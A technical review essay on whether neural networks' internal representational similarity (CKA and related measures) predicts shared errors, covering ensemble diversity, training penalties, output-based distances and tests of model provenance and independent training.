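Experiments have found evidence for both kinds of convergence. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small Transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines between cities cross. The models saw code numbers for the cities and the answers, but not the coordinates. Models trained on one kind of question ended up with very different representations of the same cities. Models trained on several kinds had more similar representations, even if they had no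 kind of question in common. This supports the idea that having to solve many tasks drives convergence. But Park computed every answer from the true coordinates, so the training data contained no falsehoods for the models to learn.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models, and varied the share of training examples that the two models in each pair had in common. Similarity generally rose with the overlap. They also made a set of images of coloured shapes and digits and changed only the labels, so that the tasks ranged from one model naming the shape and the other the digit to both naming the shape, digit and colour. Similarity rose as the tasks became more alike, and overlap in both data and tasks had the strongest effect.

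Large language models share a lot of training data. Li and colleagues note that developers trained versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Li and colleagues worry that convergence could lead to consistent errors across models, but their experiments measure similarity, not errors.

Huh and colleagues' predictions leave open whether converging models will share failures. They expect larger models to make fewer false statements if the training data are diverse and complete enough. They also expect larger models to exaggerate biases in their data less, while still reflecting them accurately. Models that accurately reproduce the same bias will share it. Huh and colleagues add that some convergence may come from developers pursuing similar goals and choosing designs that suit the available hardware.

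The evidence from outputs fits the common-data explanation better. More accurate models make more similar mistakes, according to Goel and colleagues, and agree more often when both are wrong, according to Kim and colleagues. Both findings match the prediction in the second row of the table, although part of the overlap could come from questions that are hard for every model.

Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and models that turn text into vectors for search represent common English words. The two kinds of model shared more neighbours for frequent words than for rarer ones. Their disagreement grew roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would if each model were estimating the word's meaning from a limited sample. If models also fail most on things that their training data rarely mention, their representations would be least alike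 where they fail most. Some of those failures would then come from each model's own noise, so the models might not share them.

### Sixteen language models on problems they fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models have similar representations on the problems they get wrong. They gave 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, just before the model began its answer, and used linear CKA to compare them across models.

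Most results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, whose accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%. Usama and Chang counted a problem as hard if at most four of these models solved it, and easy if at least ten did.

| What they compared | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (201) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (224) | 0.830 |
| Problems that both models in a pair got right | 0.897 |
| Problems that one got right and the other wrong | 0.935 |
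| Problems that both got wrong | 0.959 |
| Layers before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision point | 0.274 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 |

The models' representations were more alike on problems they failed than on problems they solved. Similarity was also higher on hard problems than on easy ones when measured by mutual nearest neighbours (0.645 and 0.584) and when the comparison included the two largest models (CKA of 0.901 and 0.839). The gap was wider in four models without instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Their CKA was 0.962 on problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on problems that all of them solved. The paper reports this gap as 0.117, but the two values differ by 0.135.

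This seems to support the premise that convergence extends to failures, and it fits badly with the idea that models converge because they succeed in representing reality. But the result varies by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 on common misconceptions and only 0.007 on everyday situations. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while other subjects allow many. They call this a post-hoc explanation that needs separate testing. If falsehoods inherited from web text were the main reason for the similarity, one might expect the largest gap on common misconceptions, but the gap in science was larger.

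Usama and Chang's own explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much a Transformer draws on each part of its input. Six of the models spread their attention more evenly on problems that fewer models solved (correlations of −0.41 to −0.48). Usama and Chang think that even attention produces something close to an average of the input, which would look similar in any model. On this account, the models are alike on hard problems because none of them focuses on anything specific in the input. Such similarity differs from sharing a wrong method, and it need not lead to the same wrong answer.

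In 83 of the 91 model pairs, CKA was higher on problems where the two models gave different answers (0.951 on average) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). This counts against the premise that models that represent an input similarly will give the same answer.

Similarity also fell sharply in the later layers. Usama and Chang trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and defined the decision point as the first layer where the classifier beat chance. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. The models apparently process the question similarly but produce their answers differently. The size of the drop is uncertain because a separate comparison in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

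A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on the other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. To test whether the models use this shared information, Usama and Chang removed the relevant directions from the activations. This changed 1.5% of answers in the first test, which had very few suitable problems, and 5.5% in a larger one. Models can therefore share information about whether they are likely to be right without much of it affecting their answers.

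### How far the scores can be trusted

Usama and Chang used uncorrected linear CKA on groups of problems that were small compared with the number of features, which runs into the thousands in models of this size. For two unrelated random layers with 2,000 features each, Murphy and colleagues' formula gives a CKA of 0.91 on 201 problems and 0.90 on 224, as high as the scores Usama and Chang report. Real layers should show less inflation than random ones, but the individual scores don't indicate how alike the models are.

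The comparison between hard and easy problems is harder to dismiss. The two groups are almost the same size, and by the same formula the difference in size could explain a gap of at most about 0.03, less than half of the 0.067 that Usama and Chang found. Nearest-neighbour overlap would be 0.05 or less by chance in either group, so inflation can't explain that result. But activations might vary along more directions on hard problems, which would inflate CKA more on those problems. The hard and easy groups may also contain different mixtures of the four benchmarks. A group that mixes benchmarks evenly could score higher because every model can tell a mathematics problem from a question about popular myths. Analysing each subject separately avoids this but divides the 200 problems into even smaller groups. Debiased CKA would remove the bias from small samples. Usama and Chang say that centring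 the activations reduces the concern about sample size, but linear CKA always includes centring and is still biased.

Inflation also affects the comparison with untrained models. On all 800 problems, the formula gives 0.71 for unrelated layers with 2,000 features and 0.80 for layers with 3,200, so much of the 0.864 for untrained models could be an artefact. Trained models may score lower partly because training concentrates their activity in fewer directions. However, untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours than trained ones (0.592 against 0.435, where chance would give about 0.01). Usama and Chang conclude that similar inputs and a similar architecture make models alike from the start, and that training then makes them less similar.

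This result shows a limit of using shuffled inputs as a baseline. Shuffling estimates how similar two models would look if they were unrelated, but not how similar they would look if neither had learned anything. The comparison between images and captions is less affected, because pixels and words have little surface similarity. For two language models reading the same text, a calibrated score also needs an untrained baseline.

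*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge on Synthetic Mechanistic Tasks* (2026) compares small Transformers with two older designs that read their input one step at a time, on five artificial tasks. CKA between different designs remained moderate even when all the models performed near chance. In those cases, the similarity may come from the structure of the dataset or from crude shortcuts that all the models picked up.

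Even with corrected scores, Usama and Chang's main comparison would not show which pairs of models fail together, because it averages over all pairs to find the problems on which the models are alike. Suppose every pair has a CKA score of 0.90 on hard problems and 0.83 on easy ones. Some pairs might still share almost all their errors and others very few. The hard problems are also, by definition, the ones that most models fail, so a high score on them may reflect the problems more than the particular pair of models.

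Usama and Chang nevertheless recommend choosing models for an ensemble by how differently they behave, arguing that low CKA is largely unrelated to how independently models err. This may be right, but their averages do not test it. It could be tested with the activations and answers they recorded, by comparing similarity with error consistency across the 91 pairs.

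## What reduces or predicts shared errors

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. Even if models with similar internals share more errors, making their internals different might not make them fail independently, because something else, such as common training data, might cause both the similarity and the shared errors. To find out, researchers have to change a model's internals deliberately and then look at its errors.

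### Training a network to be different inside

Wald and colleagues did this with ResNet-34, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained one network normally, then trained a new one with a penalty for resembling the first at a chosen layer. Because the features of different networks don't line up, they added a linear projection that predicts each of the new network's features from a weighted sum of the first network's features at the same position in the image.

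Training then adjusts the projection and the new network at the same time, with opposite aims:

projection: maximise S

new network: minimise classification error + λS

S measures how well the projection's predictions match the new network's activations. In the main experiments, it is the share of variance that the projection explains, averaged over all the features. It is 1 if the old network's features predict the new one's perfectly, and 0 if the predictions are no better than using each feature's average. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in these experiments. As the projection improves, the new network can keep S low only by developing features that linear combinations of the old network's features can't reproduce.

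The penalty made the middle layers almost completely dissimilar by debiased linear CKA, but it had a much smaller effect on the errors. The table gives averages over repeated runs, with the range across the four layers that Wald and colleagues tried.

| | Ordinary pair | Pair with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (kappa) | 52.0% | 44.4% to 45.6% |
| Accuracy of the new network | 94.7% | 94.3% to 94.6% |
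| Accuracy of the two combined | 95.44% | 95.54% to 95.75% |
| Same wrong class when both err | about 76% | about 73% to 74% |

The test set has 10,000 images, and each network gets about 530 of them wrong. An ordinary pair, with a kappa of 52%, shares about 290 of those errors, and the best penalised pair shares about 250. Two independent networks would share about 28, so the penalty removed about 40 of the roughly 260 shared errors above chance.

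The penalty raised the combined accuracy of two networks by at most 0.31 percentage points, or 31 images. The best result, 95.75%, came from applying the penalty at the thirteenth layer. The gain may be smaller, because another set of runs with the same layer, measure and weight reached 95.48%, almost the same as an ordinary pair. With five networks, the penalty raised combined accuracy from 95.94% to between 95.98% and 96.13%.

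### Why so much internal difference changes so few errors

One reason is that the difference stays local. CKA was low at the penalised layer and in the surrounding block. It rose sharply after the next layer that reduces the image's resolution, but stayed below the level of an ordinary pair. The last layers of both networks have to sort the same photographs into the same ten classes, which leaves them little room to differ. Penalising several layers at once spread the effect over more of the network but made it weaker at each layer.

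The new network may also be more similar to the old one than you would expect from its score. S measures only what a linear projection can predict, so the new network could hold the same information in a nonlinear form that its later layers decode. It could also contain a copy of the old solution among irrelevant activity, the problem that Qian and Pehlevan described. If ten of a layer's 256 features were exact copies of the old network's features and the other 246 were unpredictable, S would be only about 0.04. Wald and colleagues list what the dissimilar networks learn as an open question, so their results don't rule out either possibility.

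Penalised networks from separate runs were even less similar to one another than to the ordinary networks they were trained to differ from. The researchers take this as a sign that each found its own solution, but irrelevant activity that varies from run to run would produce the same pattern.

The penalty also doesn't remove the other causes of shared errors. Both networks have the same architecture and learn from the same images and labels, and some test images may be too blurred or ambiguous for any network of this kind to classify correctly.

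Training a new network to differ more strongly from an existing one can remove much more of the overlap in their errors, but it can also make the new network less accurate. Wald and colleagues also tried a penalty based on correlation instead of explained variance. At the first layer, with λ = 4, kappa fell to 1.7%, close to independence, but the new networks' average accuracy fell to 36.7%, and the pair together was less accurate than an ordinary pair. A very inaccurate second model fails nearly independently of the first because its errors depend little on the difficulty of the image.

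Wald and colleagues compared their networks only with normally trained ones. A fairer comparison would also include networks trained with an equally strong disturbance unrelated to the old network. Without it, we can't attribute the entire fall in kappa, from 52% to about 45%, to the internal difference.

### Attempts with language models

Training language models to differ has so far produced even less. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained ensembles with a penalty on CKA similarity between members. For images, linear classifiers using the combined features of these ensembles did better on unfamiliar data than classifiers using the features of ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only in their random seeds. For language, none of the many variants of the penalty produced an ensemble that predicted unfamiliar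 text better than an ordinary one. Pushing the members' predictions apart directly, or giving extra weight to badly predicted text, made no significant difference either. Yunis measured the ensembles' performance, not how many errors their members shared, but better performance is the main benefit that less correlated errors should bring.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows where the benefit goes. If an ensemble averages its members' log-probabilities, then

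ensemble loss = average loss of the members − spread

where loss measures how badly a model predicts the text and spread measures how far the members' predictions differ. A penalty that increases the spread helps only if it harms the members by less. In a small model with 2.8 million parameters, a moderate diversity penalty raised the spread by about 3.5 thousandths of a bit per byte of text and the members' average loss by 2.6, for a net gain of 0.9. A penalty twice as strong multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7 across several model sizes, but the members' higher loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the increase.

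A related approach is to increase diversity within a single model. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) argues that training makes the representations in a model's parallel streams of computation more similar, and proposes a method to keep them different. It uses an idea from finance, that investors can limit the risk of a rare large loss by holding assets that don't fall together, to bound the probability of a hallucination (a confident false statement) in terms of the correlation between streams. But all the streams learn from the same training data, so separating them may not help if the model learned a falsehood from that data.

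### Changing the training instead

Larger differences in errors come from changing how a model is trained. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with 82 others. They sorted the others by how far their training departed from that of the base model:

1. The same training from a different random start.
2. Different settings, such as the learning rate (51 models).
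3. A different architecture (17 models).
4. A different training objective on the same images (2 models).
5. Different, much larger training data (12 models).

For each pair, they measured the share of test images that exactly one of the two models got right, which they called error inconsistency. Error consistency counts these same images as disagreements. Accuracy also affects error inconsistency, so for most comparisons they kept only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet.

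Error inconsistency rose at each step down the list and was highest for models trained on different data. The models that differed most from the base model tended to have both a new training dataset and a new objective. Combining ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with ALIGN (75.5%), a model trained on images with captions, gave 83.4% accuracy.

Models trained on different data had different strengths. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, was better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better on natural ones. Models with different architectures also had different strengths, but these weren't concentrated in any particular group of classes. Even much weaker models could improve a strong one if their training was different enough. A model with 82.9% accuracy reached as much as 86.7% when combined only with models below 78%.

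This design can't isolate the effect of data, because the models in the last group often also differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and objective. The group for objectives has only two models. Every comparison also uses the same base model, so the ranking might change with a different one. Still, the pattern is much stronger than any Wald and colleagues produced by altering internals alone, and it fits Goel and colleagues' suggestion that training data may matter more than architecture in language models.

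### Shared data as a common cause

Li and colleagues varied the overlap between training sets and found that training data also affects internal similarity. Vu, Li and colleagues are more cautious in *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, a later version of this work. They report clear evidence that overlap in data and tasks correlates with similarity in image and language classifiers, but weaker trends for text generators, which are the models people now most often combine.

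*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that rankings of which vision models resemble each other carried over best between image datasets when the models were trained without labels. The link between these similarities and the models' behaviour on tasks was strongest when all the images came from a single domain.

These findings and those of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suggest that shared data makes both the representations and the errors of two models more alike. The errors become more alike because both models learn the same falsehoods and miss the same rare cases. Internal similarity would then correlate with shared errors even if changing that similarity had no effect on the errors.

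Suppose that, across many pairs of models, the amount of shared training data has a correlation of 0.7 with both internal similarity and error consistency, and that nothing else connects internal similarity to error consistency. The two will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is about as high as the common measures reached for text in the ReSi benchmark. Among pairs with the same amount of shared data, the correlation will be zero. Picking models with low internal similarity from a mixed collection would tend to give fewer shared errors than picking at random, because low similarity would tend to indicate different training data. But training two models on the same data and forcing their similarity down would not reduce their shared errors.

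A model's internals must matter to shared errors in some sense, since training data can only affect its answers by changing its weights. But a similarity score summarises the main geometry of a layer, and a shared false belief may take up a tiny part of it. A training penalty on similarity can therefore rearrange most of that geometry and leave the belief intact.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for errors that share a cause. For each question, model j gets a hidden value

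Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

where U is the same for every model, ξⱼ is private to model j, and ρ sets how much the shared part matters. Both parts follow a bell curve, and the model errs when Zⱼ falls below a threshold that matches its error rate. If two models each err on 10% of questions and ρ is 0.5, they both err on about 3.2%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Training a model again from a new random seed changes ξⱼ but not U. The formula does not identify what U stands for, however. It could be a gap in the training data or a badly worded question, and only the gap would close if one developer used better data.

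The common-cause explanation fits Wald and colleagues' results reasonably well, but not perfectly. Their networks shared all their training data, and kappa fell but stayed above 44% in the main experiments even when one layer had almost nothing in common. The evidence for the explanation also comes from separate experiments. Li and colleagues varied the data and measured similarity, while Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues varied the training and measured errors. A direct test would vary the shared data and measure both similarity and errors in the same models.

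There is also some evidence of shared weaknesses under attack. Vu and colleagues found that adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to cause errors in one image model, are more likely to cause errors in another when the two models have more similar representations.

### Family as a predictor

If shared origins cause both similarity and shared errors, a record of the models' origins might predict the errors as well as an internal similarity score would. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested part of this idea on 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. It correlated each pair's records of right and wrong answers, and the correlation averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Grouping the models by their errors alone also roughly recovered the families.

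Uneven question difficulty raises the average correlation both within and between families, but it should do so about equally, so it can't easily explain the gap. For someone looking for a backup model, the high correlation between families matters more than the gap. From the pattern of correlations, the study estimated that its 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters, where uncorrelated errors would give 17 and identical errors would give 1. Choosing models from different families therefore removes only a small part of the overlap.

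### Predicting shared errors from text

Tieman and Markou tested whether differences between language models' writing predict shared errors on other tasks, an approach that requires neither access to a model's internals nor knowledge of its origins. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, about 190,000 in all.

They measured these differences with a file compressor. A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its regularities, so if two texts have regularities in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the normalised compression distance is

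NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose x compresses to 1,000 bytes and y to 1,200. If the joined text compresses to 1,900 bytes, the distance is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200 = 0.75. If it compresses to 1,300, the distance is (1,300 − 1,000)/1,200 = 0.25.

Two models can also differ on this measure because one uses more symbols or unusual characters, whatever order it puts them in. To remove that effect, Tieman and Markou used a permutation control:

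1. Shuffle the bytes of every answer at random, which keeps its length and characters but destroys their order. Repeat this 20 times.
2. Compute the compression distances between the shuffled answers.
3. For each prompt, use regression across all 703 pairs of models to predict the real distances from the shuffled ones.
4. Keep the part of each real distance that the regression doesn't explain, and average it over the prompts.

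The remainder reflects how each model orders its text. Tieman and Markou call it "inferred generative-process diversity", though they say it does not recover the computation inside a model.

To measure correlated failure, they tested the same models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. The measure is the share of cases with at least one of two models wrong in which both give the same wrong answer. In the earlier example of two models that each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, at least one model is wrong on 160 questions and both give the same wrong answer on 24, so the share is 24/160 = 0.15.

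They then correct for matches expected by chance. Two independent models with 10% error rates would both be wrong on 0.01/0.19, or about 5%, of the questions that at least one gets wrong. The chance that their wrong answers match depends on how tempting the wrong options are, which Tieman and Markou estimate from the other 36 models. If that chance is one half, the two models would give the same wrong answer on a share of 0.026 of these questions, and an observed share of 0.15 becomes a corrected score of (0.15 − 0.026)/(1 − 0.026) ≈ 0.13. The correction accounts for tempting options but not for questions that are hard for every model, so uneven difficulty probably raises the scores of all pairs.

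Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. After controls for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their answers, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216 across the ten benchmarks (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten and strongest on two sets of very difficult questions, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340).

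A correlation this small gives little help in choosing between particular models. When two pairs of models are alike on the controls, the pair with less similar writing will have the lower rate of correlated failure about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is easier to see over the whole range, where the average corrected score fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar.

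The estimate is also less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval reflects variation between benchmarks, but the same 38 models took all ten. When Tieman and Markou resampled the models instead, only four of the ten benchmarks had intervals that excluded zero. The result also depends on the controls. With accuracy as the only control, the average was −0.148 using ranks, but −0.026 assuming a straight-line relationship between accuracy and shared errors. They argue that ranks fit the data better. With the raw compression distance, without the permutation control, the relationship reversed, and more distant pairs shared slightly more wrong answers.

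Tieman and Markou used only model outputs, so their result can't show whether representations predict shared errors. Their distance is still a baseline that scores based on internal representations should beat, because anyone who can query two models can compute it. They did not control for whether models shared a developer or family, so the distance may partly reflect common origins through style. They leave for future work whether choosing models that are far apart on this measure makes an ensemble more reliable.

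## Whether an internal measure can support a claim of diversity

Someone who sells or deploys a pair of models might argue that the two score low on representational similarity, so they will not fail together. The argument needs five premises:

1. The score is valid and calibrated.
2. A low score means that the two models compute their answers differently.
3. Models that compute their answers differently make different errors.
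4. This also holds on the rare or unfamiliar inputs that matter most.
5. An outsider can check the score, and nobody can lower it cheaply without changing how the model behaves.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

### What counts as a low score

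Debiasing removes the worst calibration errors. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* to reduce the linear CKA between two unrelated random layers from 0.976 to 0.001.

It doesn't settle what counts as low similarity, though. Tang and colleagues also compared seven open language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, none of which derives from another. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, debiased CKA between them ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. The same seven architectures averaged 0.46 with random weights. A trained pair that scored 0.5 would therefore be less alike than any of these trained pairs, but still slightly more alike than the average untrained pair.

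Other probe sets give very different values. In the small 2026 test on 10,000 general texts, debiased CKA between models from different families averaged at most 0.11. The two tests used different models and inputs, so they don't contradict each other, but a score of 0.3 would look low in one and high in the other. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with scores for many other pairs measured the same way.

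### From a low score to different errors

Even a well-calibrated low similarity score doesn't establish that two models compute differently. A neuron that the readout ignores can lower linear CKA to 0.16 without changing any answer.

The result can also depend on which internal measure someone picks. Tang and colleagues propose a method called TrFP, which compares how each layer changes the representation. For every input and layer, it records three numbers:

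- the size of the change relative to the size of the activation vector
- how much that ratio differs from the previous layer's
- how far the vector has moved from its starting point

Across 672 pairs of models without a common base model, the average score was 0.73 with a method that uses linear CKA and 0.25 with TrFP. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but both methods treat 0.5 as the line between related and unrelated models. A seller could therefore call the same two models similar or different, depending on which measure they chose.

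TrFP also rates the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as unrelated, although they come from the same developer and generation. Their debiased CKA was 0.798, at the top of the range for the seven models. The rating is correct for TrFP's purpose, because neither model derives from the other. But a shared developer makes matching errors more likely, so a low TrFP score would be poor evidence that these two models fail on different questions.

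Even when two models do compute differently, most of their shared errors may also remain, as happened when Wald and colleagues trained image classifiers to have dissimilar internal representations. Models with different internals probably tend to make different errors, which can justify trying one pair of models before another. That tendency can't justify claiming that a particular pair will not fail together, because even the least similar pair may share many failures.

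### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a probe set of 1,000 ordinary inputs has less than a 10% chance of containing any of its failures. The similarity score is then based only on inputs that both models handle correctly.

Similarity scores measured on ordinary inputs sometimes predict how models behave on unusual ones. Ding and colleagues found this for copies of BERT with the same pretraining, but the link was much weaker when pretraining also varied, as it usually does between models that people combine for diversity.

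Because a probe set needs no correct answers, a hospital could compare two models on scans from a new machine before any doctor had labelled them. But the hospital would have to guess which unfamiliar inputs will matter, and a score on one kind of input can't replace a score on another. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to distinguish models derived from Llama-2-7B from unrelated ones. The gap between the two groups' CKA scores was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements.

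### Lowering the score on purpose

Research on model theft is useful for judging whether someone could fake a low similarity score. A person passing off a copied model as original wants it to look different from its source, and a seller with a weak diversity claim also wants their model to look different from others.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers cannot evade detection by fine-tuning a model to push its representations away from the original's, because the models they produced this way were unusable. Davari and colleagues, however, manipulated CKA in small image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. Large language models may be harder to manipulate than small classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues' result rules out only the method they tried. Adding activity that the readout ignores might still work.

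Scores based on weights can also be lowered, with some loss of performance. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) attacked their own test for shared ancestry on small networks. Lowering a derived model's score to the level of unrelated models reduced its performance by 1.5%, and pushing the score reliably below that level reduced it by 12%. They don't claim that the losses would be the same for other attacks or larger models.

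An auditor could make manipulation harder by keeping the probe set secret, so that a developer couldn't tune a model to those inputs. The auditor could also use Qian and Pehlevan's regression test, which added noise doesn't defeat. These steps would help with the last premise but wouldn't strengthen the link between internal differences and errors, which is the weakest part of the argument.

### High scores as evidence of common origin

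High similarity scores may be more useful than low ones. Many things can lower a score without changing a model's answers, but a calibrated score is high only when the models have a common origin or have learned similar things separately. If researchers can tell these two cases apart, a buyer could use a high score to learn that two apparently separate models depend on the same source.

Zhang and colleagues built REEF, the best-known method of this kind. It computes linear CKA between two models on 200 TruthfulQA questions, usually at the 18th layer. In their tests, models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged 0.96 against the original, and unrelated models averaged 0.24. The score stayed above 0.99 even for Llemma, a mathematics model trained on about 700 billion more tokens.

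Tang and colleagues could not reproduce such a clear gap. They compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from the same seven families, giving 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Each method counted a pair as related if the pair scored at least 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs caught | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, position by position | 91.7% | 100% |
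| ICS | Combinations of weights chosen to resist reordering of neurons | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations at one layer, by linear CKA | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations along directions for chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes in activations from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

(PCS can't compare models with compressed weights, so its figures come from 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.)

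REEF flagged every unrelated pair as related. Newer models may be more alike than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024, or the two teams may have processed the activations differently before computing CKA. Debiasing didn't solve the problem. In a smaller comparison of 14 models, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher against the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

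The fixed cut-off of 0.5 causes much of the trouble, because CKA still ranks pairs fairly well. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran REEF on 34 public models and found that related pairs scored higher than unrelated ones about 95% to 97% of the time. The true source of a derived model ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. A CKA score is therefore a reason to investigate if it is unusually high compared with the scores of other pairs, but a score of 0.7 on its own is not suspicious.

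TrFP's perfect result also calls for caution, because Tang and colleagues both designed the method and ran the comparison, and seven families make only 21 pairs. A method with a 13% chance of wrongly linking two new families would still make no mistakes on 21 pairs about one time in 20.

### Testing for independent training

Tests that examine weights as well as activations have lower error rates than CKA. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that the order of neurons depends on a network's random starting weights and that fine-tuning preserves it. Their basic test works as follows:

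1. Take the same layer in two models of the same design.
2. Match each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, with no repeats.
3. Check whether the matching follows the original order, so that neuron 17 matches neuron 17.

If the two models started from separate random weights, the matching is effectively a random shuffle. This lets Zhu and colleagues calculate an exact p-value, the chance of seeing an order at least this well preserved in independent models. They tested the 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B design and detected all 69 related pairs.

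Someone could defeat this test by shuffling a copied model's neurons, so Zhu and colleagues have a second version. It matches neurons twice, using two sets of activations that any such shuffle must reorder in the same way. If the two matchings agree, the models are related. This version has no exact guarantee, but its p-values on the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models. In practice, a threshold of 0.05 should therefore give about 5% false alarms.

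Thakur and Khoury multiply the weights leading into a block of neurons by the weights leading out of it, which gives a product that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. They then remove a component that all trained networks of this type develop and compare what remains. On two sets of small networks, the resulting score separated derived models from the rest perfectly. On the same benchmarks, related pairs outscored unrelated ones 100% and 99% of the time with SVCCA, and 83% and 86% of the time with CKA. On public models, Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 or more against two lightly modified derivatives, 0.336 against the heavily retrained CodeLlama, and no more than 0.0004 against seven separately trained models of the same design.

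These tests are accurate because they check for something narrow. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned to copy the other's outputs. They trained two copies of the language model OLMo on the same dataset from different starting weights, and their tests correctly found the two independent. Wald and colleagues' ordinary pairs of image classifiers differed in the same way, and their error consistency was 52%. Thakur and Khoury's score was also about 0.002 for distilled students, which are trained to imitate another model's outputs and could easily pick up its mistakes.

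Evidence that two models share weights is a good reason to doubt a claim of diversity, but evidence that they were trained independently does little to support one. Shared weights also don't determine how similarly two models will behave. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that the next-token predictions of two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

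### What a test adds to the developer's own account

A developer can disclose a model's base model, its training data and any models it learned from. An honest and complete disclosure covers more than any weight test can. But developers can leave things out, and Zhang and colleagues mention some who built on other companies' models but claimed to have trained their own from scratch.

A weight test can check the disclosed base model. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2-70B. They also identified the layers Meta had probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1-8B down to make Llama 3.2-3B. Meta's own statement that it had pruned the larger model was less detailed. Neither their test nor Thakur and Khoury's shows which of two related models came first.

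Outsiders can look for clues of shared training data and distillation in the models' outputs, the simplest being an unusual number of matching errors. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models with a documented connection gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched even more often, though they have no publicly stated connection. This doesn't prove a common origin, but it would justify asking the developers about one.

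Other methods build fingerprints from outputs:

- *TokenPrint* (2026) compares which tokens two models rank as most likely. Pairs from the same lineage outscored other pairs about 86% of the time, or 85% after calibration.
- *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the distribution of a single output token. It assigned 163 models to their documented families with 59.5% accuracy, where chance would give 18.4%.

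These error rates are much worse than those of the weight tests, although some of the errors may be useful. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that one test of output similarity wrongly rated two Pythia models as not independent, when they came from separate training runs on similar data. This is a false alarm in a dispute about copied weights, but the test should warn someone choosing a backup model that two models behave alike because they learned from similar data.

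### Closed weights

A company that combines two proprietary models usually can't compare their internals or test whether they share a base model, because it can only send them prompts.

Developers could have their models compared without sharing the weights. Linear CKA needs only a table of inner products between each model's activations on different inputs, so two developers could each send an auditor a table for the same probe set. But such a table determines the layer's activations on those inputs, up to a rotation, so it reveals a lot about the model. The auditor also couldn't tell whether the table came from the model that customers use. And the developers would see the probe set when they ran it, which would make the score easier to manipulate. An auditor with direct access to the deployed model could avoid the last two problems.

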